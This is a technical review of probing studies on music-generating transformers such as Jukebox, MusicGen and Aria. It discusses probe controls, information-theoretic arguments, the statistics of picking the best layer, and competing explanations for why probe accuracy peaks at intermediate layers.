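*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) points out that control tasks test whether to trust a positive result, and that a negative result needs a power analysis instead, which estimates how strong a signal would have to be for the probe to detect it. The low scores for musical key in Aria's early layers would be worth checking this way, because the probe had few training bars per key.

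### The information argument

Pimentel and colleagues apply the data processing inequality, which Alain and Bengio had used for image classifiers, to BERT's activations and the original sentence. It also applies to the layers of a music generator that receives no text. If X is the sequence of audio codes and Hₗ the vectors at every position of layer l, then

I(T; Hₗ₊₁) ≤ I(T; Hₗ) ≤ I(T; X).

Layer 36 of Jukebox therefore cannot contain more information about the key than layer 1, so a higher score at layer 36 must mean the key is easier to read there.

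If different inputs always produce different activations, every layer holds the same information about the input. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT's activations differ in this way. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that this holds with probability one for standard language models that predict the next token, even for the last token's vector alone. They compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no two prompts with the same vector at any layer. They also wrote an algorithm that recovered the exact prompts from one layer's activations. They leave music transformers as an open problem, but Jukebox also predicts discrete symbols one after another, so it probably behaves similarly.

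On this view, probe accuracy can fall near the end of MusicGen even if the last layers still contain information about the key. A perfect probe with access to the whole sequence would score the same at every layer, and more flexible probes should generally give flatter curves than linear ones. In ELMo, for example, the first two layers differ by 0.6 points with a linear probe and by 0.3 with a probe that has a hidden layer.

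But most music probes receive only an average over time, and the inequality does not apply to averages in the same way. The average at layer l + 1 depends on all the vectors at layer l, not just on their average. For example, suppose layer l represents C as (1, 0, 0) and G as (0, 1, 0), and the next layer uses attention to set the third number to 1 whenever a G follows a C.

| Sequence | Average before the layer | Average after the layer |
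|---|---|---|
| C, G | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| G, C | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

The order of the two chords cannot be recovered from the average before the layer, but it can be recovered completely afterwards. The full sequence already contained the order, and the layer put it in a form that survives averaging. The same can happen with probes that use only the last position, because that position's vector initially contains only its own code. A rising curve can therefore mean that a property has become easier to read, or that it has moved into the part that the probe is given. Training a second probe on the whole sequence at each layer would help tell these apart.

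The main reply to the information argument is that it assumes an ideal reader. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure only what a limited family of predictors can extract. Their quantity, V-information, is

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R),

where H_V is the lowest average number of bits per label that any predictor in the family V can achieve, without R in the first term and with it in the second. Computation can increase this kind of information.

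The 12 major and 12 minor triads show how large the difference can be. A list of the sounding pitch classes contains one bit of information about whether a triad is major or minor, but a linear probe cannot separate the two from such a list, so it can use none of that information. If a later layer computed the triad's quality and stored it as one number, the usable information would rise from zero to one bit, while the mutual information would stay the same.

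A probe score also depends on how much labelled data the probe has. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) revises the earlier argument by asking how much information a learner with finite data can extract. Under its definition, processing the input can improve a learner's predictions, and a representation can even make them worse. With very little data, a learner given BERT's long vectors overfitted and predicted worse than one that ignored the input. The emotion task used to probe Jukebox has 744 examples, with 4,800 numbers representing each clip, so overfitting is a risk there too.

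Under these replies, layer curves can still measure access, but only relative to the kind of probe and the number of examples. Pimentel and colleagues themselves had called for a precise definition of ease of extraction. Description length, V-information and the Bayesian version are different attempts to define it.

### Choosing the best of many layers

Even a well-designed probe gives a noisy score. If its true accuracy is p, then on n independent test clips the standard error is

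√(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose every layer of a model has a true accuracy of 80 per cent. The highest measured score will be above 80, because picking the highest score favours layers whose measurement error was upward. If the errors were independent, the excess would be about 1.95 standard errors with 24 layers and 2.4 with 72.

| Test clips | Standard error | Average excess, best of 24 layers | Average excess, best of 72 layers |
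|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.3 points | 4.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 3,000 | 0.7 points | 1.4 points | 1.7 points |

In practice, the layers' errors are correlated. If the correlation between every pair of layers were 0.75, the excess would be half as large, but still more than two points with 300 clips and 24 layers.

Comparing the best intermediate layer with the last layer favours the intermediate layers, because a 24-layer model has 22 or 23 of them, depending on whether one counts the first, and only one last layer. If all 24 layers were equally good, some earlier layer would still beat the final one by chance 23 times out of 24, or 96 per cent of the time. A lead for the best earlier layer is therefore evidence that it is better only if the lead is larger than chance would produce.

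One simple remedy is to pick the layer on validation clips and score it on separate test clips, as Castellon and colleagues did with layer 36. Another is to fix the layers in advance. Kanatas and colleagues compared two fixed depths, so the middle layer's average lead over the final one in their study is free of this bias. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* also avoids it in its main results, because no layer was chosen after its score was known.

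When two layers are tested on the same clips, the difference between their scores depends only on the clips where just one layer gives the right answer. Suppose that, out of 300 clips, layer A alone is right on 18 and layer B alone on 9. Layer A then leads by three points, with a standard error of about √27/300, or 1.7 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 3.3 points at 80 per cent accuracy, making the evidence for a difference look much weaker than it is.

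### What the music studies report

The table compares six of the main studies. A dash means that the study does not appear to report the control.

| Study | Simpler input | Random comparison | Untrained copy | Separation of training and test data | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castellon and colleagues (Jukebox) | Chroma, MFCC | – | – | By clip | – |
| Wei and colleagues (Jukebox, MusicGen) | Chroma, MFCC, spectrogram, codec | – | – | By tempo range for tempo, otherwise by clip | – |
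| Yagi and colleagues (Jukebox, MusicGen) | – | Random points | – | No held-out notes | – |
| Kanatas and colleagues (12 models) | – | – | – | By clip; genre clips filtered for known faults | – |
| Silberschein and colleagues (Aria) | – | – | – | Existing split of the chorales | Patching, steering |
| Vohra and colleagues (ACE-Step 1.5) | Word counts, word vectors | Shuffled artist labels | – | By song, with separate probes within each genre | – |

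The most obvious missing control is an untrained copy of the model. It requires no new labels, and for an open model such as MusicGen it takes little more work than repeating the existing experiment. None of the six studies appears to report a control task in Hewitt and Liang's sense either, although SynTheory's repeated notes and chords would suit one well.

The lack of an untrained copy as a control matters most for claims that training has taught the generator harmony. It matters less for practical questions, such as which layer to use for a key detector, because the answer doesn't depend on why a layer works. Kanatas and colleagues mainly address a practical question of this kind. They define a good layer as one that scores well under a fixed probe and procedure, and they warn that a score partly reflects the probe's capacity. For their transposition measure, they divided the clips into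 training and test sets before transposing them, so that two versions of a clip could not end up in different sets.

### Decodable structure and "understanding"

MusicGen was trained without chord labels, yet probes can read the order of chords from its activations far better than from its codec's output. The model seems to have learned to combine notes over time because this helped it predict what came next. In Aria, probes for key also supplied directions that steered cadences towards the expected chords. If understanding means having internal states that follow musical relationships and influence the output, these results are evidence that generators have a limited understanding of music theory.

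A probe is a classifier, so it can be right for the wrong reasons. In *Classification accuracy is not enough* (2013), which Kanatas and colleagues cite, the music researcher Bob Sturm warned that a high score for genre recognition does not show that a system recognises genre. The system may be relying on cues that happen to go with the labels in one dataset but have no musical relevance. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) gives the same warning about language models, where correlated labels can lead a probe to pick up style instead of the intended concept.

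That paper calls linear probes a necessary but not sufficient test of whether a model represents a concept. The test is indeed not sufficient, but it isn't necessary either, because a network could store chord quality in a nonlinear form and still use it. *Excess Separability* is more careful, and treats a failed linear probe as only weak evidence that a property is absent.

Belinkov reviews experiments that test whether models use the information probes can read from them. In one, every training example had the same value for a property, so the property could not help with the task, yet probes could still learn to read it. In another, removing a property that probes read well did not always hurt a language model's predictions much. But a third experiment suggests that models do use some of this information, because adjusting a model's activations with a probe's gradients improved its results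 on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement. Belinkov concludes that, with good controls, probes can support relative claims about how easily a property can be extracted, but claims about whether a model uses the property need interventions.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that when researchers conclude that a network computes a feature because a linear probe can read it, they are claiming something other than what they measured. It also questions evidence from interventions, because a large network may have several routes that can each produce the same output, so blocking one may change nothing even though the network normally uses it.

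An activation can also encode information it wasn't designed to hold. Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues tested a model designed to put timbre in one vector and musical structure in another. A probe on the structure vector identified 40.1 per cent of SynTheory's notes. Adding the timbre vector changed the accuracy by 31.8 points, so the timbre vector evidently contained considerable information about pitch. They also changed the pitch, tempo or instrument of a clip and checked whether the expected vector changed. This tests what a representation responds to more directly than a single accuracy score does.

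The labels for some properties are uncertain. Kanatas and colleagues note that disagreement among human annotators can limit how small a difference a benchmark can detect. This applies much more to emotion or similarity than to the notes of a synthetic chord.

Much of the dispute comes from using "encode" for several different claims. The evidence that generators contain readable information about pitch, key and chord order is strong. The evidence that they use this information is reasonably good for key in Aria and for single notes in MusicGen, where steering changed the pitch classes in the generated audio. It is weak for chord quality in MusicGen, because steering hardly changed it even though probes with a hidden layer could read it almost perfectly.

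## Why scores often peak before the final layer

Text and image generators show similar layer curves, so the cause is probably not specific to music. The last layers may reshape the activations to predict the next code, which would make properties of the whole clip harder to read. Intermediate layers may also gather context into a rich representation that later layers compress. The peak could also come from the measurement, such as the pooling or the choice of tasks. More than one of these explanations may be right, because both the rise and the fall in scores need explaining.

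### The same curve in images and text

In *Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (2020), Chen, Radford and colleagues trained transformers to predict an image's pixels one after another, much as Jukebox predicts audio codes. They averaged each layer's vectors over the image and trained linear probes on the averages to identify the object shown. In a 48-layer model, accuracy rose until about the middle layer and then fell. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, using the final layer instead of the best one lowered accuracy by 2.4 per cent. OpenAI's *Image GPT*, a summary of the same work, describes the rise as sharp and the decline as mild.

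Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested language models on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The average gain ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, although part of any gain comes from picking the best of many layers.

| Model | Training task | Best layers |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia (text) | Predict the next token | Intermediate |
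| Mamba (text, not a transformer) | Predict the next token | Intermediate |
| BERT (text) | Fill in hidden words | Intermediate |
| AIM (images) | Predict the next patch | Intermediate |
| BEiT and MAE (images) | Fill in hidden patches | Final |
| DINOv2 (images) | Match altered copies of an image | Final |
| ViT (images) | Predict human labels | Final |

Skean and colleagues conclude that autoregressive training is the main reason scores peak before the final layer. The image models fit this conclusion, but BERT and the music models MusicFM and MuQ do not. These three are trained to fill in hidden parts of their input, yet they also do best before the final layer. Only one of the image models is autoregressive, and the image models differ in more than their training task.

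### Reshaping for the next code

A generator uses its final vector only to score possible next codes. Suppose a jazz clip and a rock clip both stop in the middle of the same held note, and the same codes are likely to follow. Their final vectors can then be almost identical without harming the prediction. Training doesn't reward the last layer for keeping the two genres apart, and any genre information it does keep may take up only a small part of the vector.

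Chen and colleagues proposed this explanation for images. They suggest that each position first gathers information from its surroundings, and the later layers then use that information to predict the next pixel. They contrast this with networks trained on labels, such as ResNet-50, whose last layers must separate the classes.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared how well probes could read information from each layer with how well the same language models could predict answers from that layer. On school science questions, linear probes did best between 25 and 75 per cent of the depth and then declined. Applying the model's own output map to each layer gave answers that barely improved until about half depth and then got better up to the end. The output map is fitted to the final layer, as in the DecoderLens experiment on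 MusicGen, so part of this late improvement comes from the fit. The probes' decline is better evidence because that fit doesn't explain it.

Some models are trained to turn a text or a page image into vectors for searching, so they have to produce a summary at the end. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) reports that one of them, jina-embeddings-v4, did best at its final layer, which scored more than 2.5 points above every intermediate layer. In a smaller model from the Qwen family, layer 20 of 28 scored 80.16 and the final layer 80.10. The explanation predicts this lack of a large drop. However, every score also used a summary vector from the final layer, which would hide some of the differences between layers.

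The image model MAE may be a weaker counterexample than it seems, because its last encoder layer is an intermediate layer of the full trained network. That layer feeds a separate decoder, which reconstructs the hidden patches and which researchers normally discard before probing. BEiT has no such decoder, so its rising curve is still evidence against the claim that predicting small pieces always lowers probing scores in the last layers.

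*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) reports the evidence that is hardest to reconcile with the idea that predicting the next token pushes out everything else in the final layers. The study probed five 32-layer language models using the last token's vector, which the final layer turns into a prediction. Probes for grammar, coherence and sentiment performed best in the intermediate layers and mostly stayed close to that level afterwards, although this explanation predicts a drop. Another result does fit the explanation. Probes for which words occurred in the text got worse in the early layers and improved again later, probably because the model needs information about specific words to produce its output.

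This explanation can be tested. If it is right, the drop in probe scores towards the final layer should shrink or disappear when the same network is trained on the same data to summarise clips instead of predicting codes. Within a single generator, the drop should also be larger for properties that have little effect on the next code.

### A rich representation that is later compressed

The second explanation concerns intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which the activations vary. Cheng and colleagues estimated it in five language models, using 20-token passages of text. It peaked between about layers 6 and 20 in four of the models and between layers 17 and 23 in the fifth. Untrained models had no such peak, and the dimension stayed low when the words in the text were shuffled, so the peak depends on both training and meaningful input. Kanatas and colleagues later measured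 intrinsic dimension in music models.

Probes for grammar and meaning also reached their best scores in this band. This is good evidence that intermediate layers assemble something new from the context, which explains why scores rise in the first half of a layer curve but not why they fall in the second. Dimension fell after the peak but the scores stayed high, so a layer can lose dimensions without losing the information these probes use. The information argument supports the same conclusion, since a later layer may hold the same information in a different arrangement.

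Skean and colleagues find that the middle layers of autoregressive transformers are the most compressed, meaning that the token vectors within one text have the lowest entropy there. Entropy is low when most of the variation lies along a few directions. Cheng and colleagues seem to report the opposite, but they take one vector from each of many texts, and a layer can have little variety within a text and a lot between texts.

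Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found a simple source for the low entropy. In the middle layers, the vector of the first token becomes hundreds or thousands of times longer than usual. Let M be its squared length, R the sum of the squared lengths of all the other vectors, and α a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the others line up with it. They prove that the largest singular value σ₁ of the activations satisfies

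σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

The share of the total that lies along the main direction is therefore at least (M + αR)/(M + R). Take a text of 100 tokens in which the first vector has length 1,000 and the others length 10. Then M is 1,000,000 and R is 99 × 100 = 9,900, so even with α = 0 the share is at least

1,000,000 / 1,009,900 ≈ 99 per cent.

By this measure the layer is almost completely compressed, yet the other 99 vectors may be as varied as before.

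To test the cause, the researchers removed the feed-forward part's contribution to the first token in the first layer of Llama 3. Entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, which shows that the long vector produces the compression in that model. The reported effects are limited to entropy, attention and vector length, so the ablation does not show that compression produces good probe scores. There is reason to doubt that it does, because in Skean and colleagues' comparison, BERT and Mamba do best at intermediate layers without a deep dip in entropy.

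*Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) describes language models that could settle whether compression makes the middle layers easy to probe. Their attention has an extra gate, and they show no clear compression dip. If compression is the cause, probing scores should follow a flatter curve across the layers of these models than across those of ordinary transformers. If the curves have the same peak, compression is at most a side effect.

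### How the measurement can create a peak

Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, computed 617 layer curves for 25 text models. They compared several ways of pooling, including averaging over all tokens and taking only the CLS token, which many text models place at the start to summarise the input. With averaging, the best layer was in the first third of the network in 61 per cent of curves. With the CLS token, it was in the last third in 67 per cent.

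These two figures exaggerate the effect of pooling, because Batra and colleagues used averaging only for classification tasks but used the CLS token for other tasks as well. Their more detailed counts allow a fairer comparison, limited to classification and to models trained only to fill in hidden words. Some layer in the first third came within one percentage point of the best layer in 49 of 56 curves with averaging, compared with 18 of 55 with the CLS token. The models and tasks are nearly the same in both sets, so pooling must account for most of the difference.

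The CLS token's input vector is the same for every text, so a probe on it starts at chance and can improve only as attention brings in information from other positions. An average over all token vectors includes every word from the start. In music models, the same difference should hold between the average and the last vector in the sequence.

Pooling can change which layer scores highest without causing the drop at the final layer. In models trained to restore missing stretches of text, the final layer scored 30 points below the best layer on classification when pooling averaged the tokens, and still scored 19 points below it when pooling used only the last token. The best layer was in the first third of the model both times.

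The choice of tasks also affects where scores peak. The best layer was in the first third for 42 per cent of the classification curves, but for only 13 per cent of the curves for tasks that compare two texts. The choice of tasks probably doesn't explain everything, though, because other kinds of test give similar results. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews comparisons between language models and recordings of people's brain activity, in which the match also often peaks in intermediate layers.

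Some curves are also too flat for the position of the peak to mean much. For autoregressive models answering multiple-choice questions from the CLS position, the best layer was in the first third in 46 per cent of curves. But an early layer came within one point of the best in every one of them, and the final layer scored only half a point below the best on average.

The scale of the activations is a less obvious cause. Many probes are trained with a penalty λ|w|² on the size of their weights. If two classes differ by d along some direction, the probe needs a weight of 1/d to separate their scores by one, which adds a penalty of λ/d². The penalty is λ at d = 1 and 10,000λ at d = 0.01. The same class difference can therefore be easy to learn at one layer and nearly impossible at another, although rescaling would make the two layers equivalent. A very long first vector could have a similar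 effect by shifting every average by a large constant. MusicGen also begins each sequence with a special token, so it may have such a vector.

Rescaling every number in a layer to the same spread before training the probe would test whether scale causes the drop in scores near the final layer. If the drop disappears, scale was the cause. The effect of probe size should also be tested. If only linear probes show the drop, the later layers still encode the property, but in a form that linear probes can't read as well.

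Which layer scores best can also depend on the material. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) compared a language model's representations of text it was given with those of text it generated. Intermediate layers did best for the supplied text, but late layers did about as well as any for the generated text. Given the same preceding tokens, an autoregressive transformer computes the same vector for a token whether a person or the model supplied it, so the difference must come from the texts or from how the study compared them. Most of the layer curves for Jukebox and MusicGen come from supplied audio, and curves for music the models generated might look different.

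### A hypothesis about late tonal peaks

Kanatas and colleagues do not test why tonal tasks peak later than most others in autoregressive music models. One hypothesis is that the last layers serve to predict the next code. Pitch and harmony would then stay readable because the next code depends on them directly, while genre would fade because it hardly affects what comes next once the recent sound is known.

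A half-second note covers 25 time steps in MusicGen. At 24 of them, the best prediction mostly continues the pitch already sounding. If the note were a semitone higher, different codes would be likely at each of those steps, so the final vector has to reflect the difference. Replacing "jazz" with "rock" while keeping the last second of sound unchanged would probably alter the prediction much less.

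The hypothesis works best for single notes and chords. Key is harder to explain because, like genre, it usually stays the same throughout a clip. Key matters mainly when a new note begins, which happens at only a few of MusicGen's time steps. In the piano model Aria, however, new notes are a large part of what the model predicts, and the key probe did best at the last layer, which fits the hypothesis. But the probe for major or minor mode peaked just past the middle of the same network, which doesn't fit unless mode matters much less than key for choosing the next note.

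Other results count against a simple version of this explanation. The next code also depends on which instrument is playing and whether a drum is about to sound, so probes should still be able to read instruments and beats from late layers, yet rhythm tasks score highest in the intermediate layers. In masked music models, scores on tonal tasks also peak early, even though some of these models learn to predict features that follow pitch closely.

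Pooling is another possible explanation. If the key probes read only the last vector in a generator's sequence, as some of Kanatas and colleagues' other measures do, the late peak might partly reflect how many layers the model needs to combine the notes of a whole clip at one position. This would not explain a late peak for chords, which the probe must predict at each moment.

A direct test would measure how much each property affects the prediction. Let p be MusicGen's probabilities for the next code after a clip, and q the probabilities after an edited copy in which only one property has changed. The distance between them is

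D = ½ Σ |p(k) − q(k)|,

summed over all codes k. It is 0 if the edit changes nothing and 1 if the two predictions have no code in common. If the hypothesis is right, properties with a large D should peak later than properties with a small one. Training a copy of the model to predict the code one second ahead would be a stronger test. The pitch sounding now would then matter less and the key more, so the pitch curve should fall earlier and the key curve should hold up for longer.

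### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Each experiment in the table changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed. Each entry gives the expected result if the column's explanation is the main cause of the drop.

| Experiment | Reshaping for prediction | Compression | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train one architecture on the same music with different objectives | The drop shrinks when the last layer has to summarise the clip | The drop follows the loss of dimensions, whatever the objective | The curves stay similar |
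| Repeat one layer curve with several pooling methods | The drop remains | The drop remains | The peak moves or the drop disappears |
| Rescale every layer before training the probe | The drop remains | The drop remains | The drop shrinks |
| Prevent compression during training | The drop remains | The curve flattens | The curve changes only if the scale does |

Training one architecture with different objectives is the most informative of these experiments, but it also takes the most compute. Comparing existing models can't replace it, because they differ in much more than their objectives. A fairly small generator might be enough, since image models and music models of very different sizes show the drop in scores after the peak.

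The two measurement experiments need no new generator. For the small MusicGen, three pooling methods, two scalings and three probe sizes at each of 24 layers would take

3 × 2 × 3 × 24 = 432 probes

for one task, about a third of the number that Wei and colleagues trained for SynTheory. Running them for both key and genre would also show whether the gap between tonal and other tasks survives a change of pooling.

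Until someone runs these experiments, the evidence favours a combination of causes. Gathering context explains well why scores rise. The shift towards prediction is the most plausible reason they later fall, because scores often don't fall in models trained to summarise their input. Pooling and the choice of tasks strongly influence where the peak appears. Compression has the weakest support as a cause, since scores can stay high after the dimension falls and can peak in models that barely compress.
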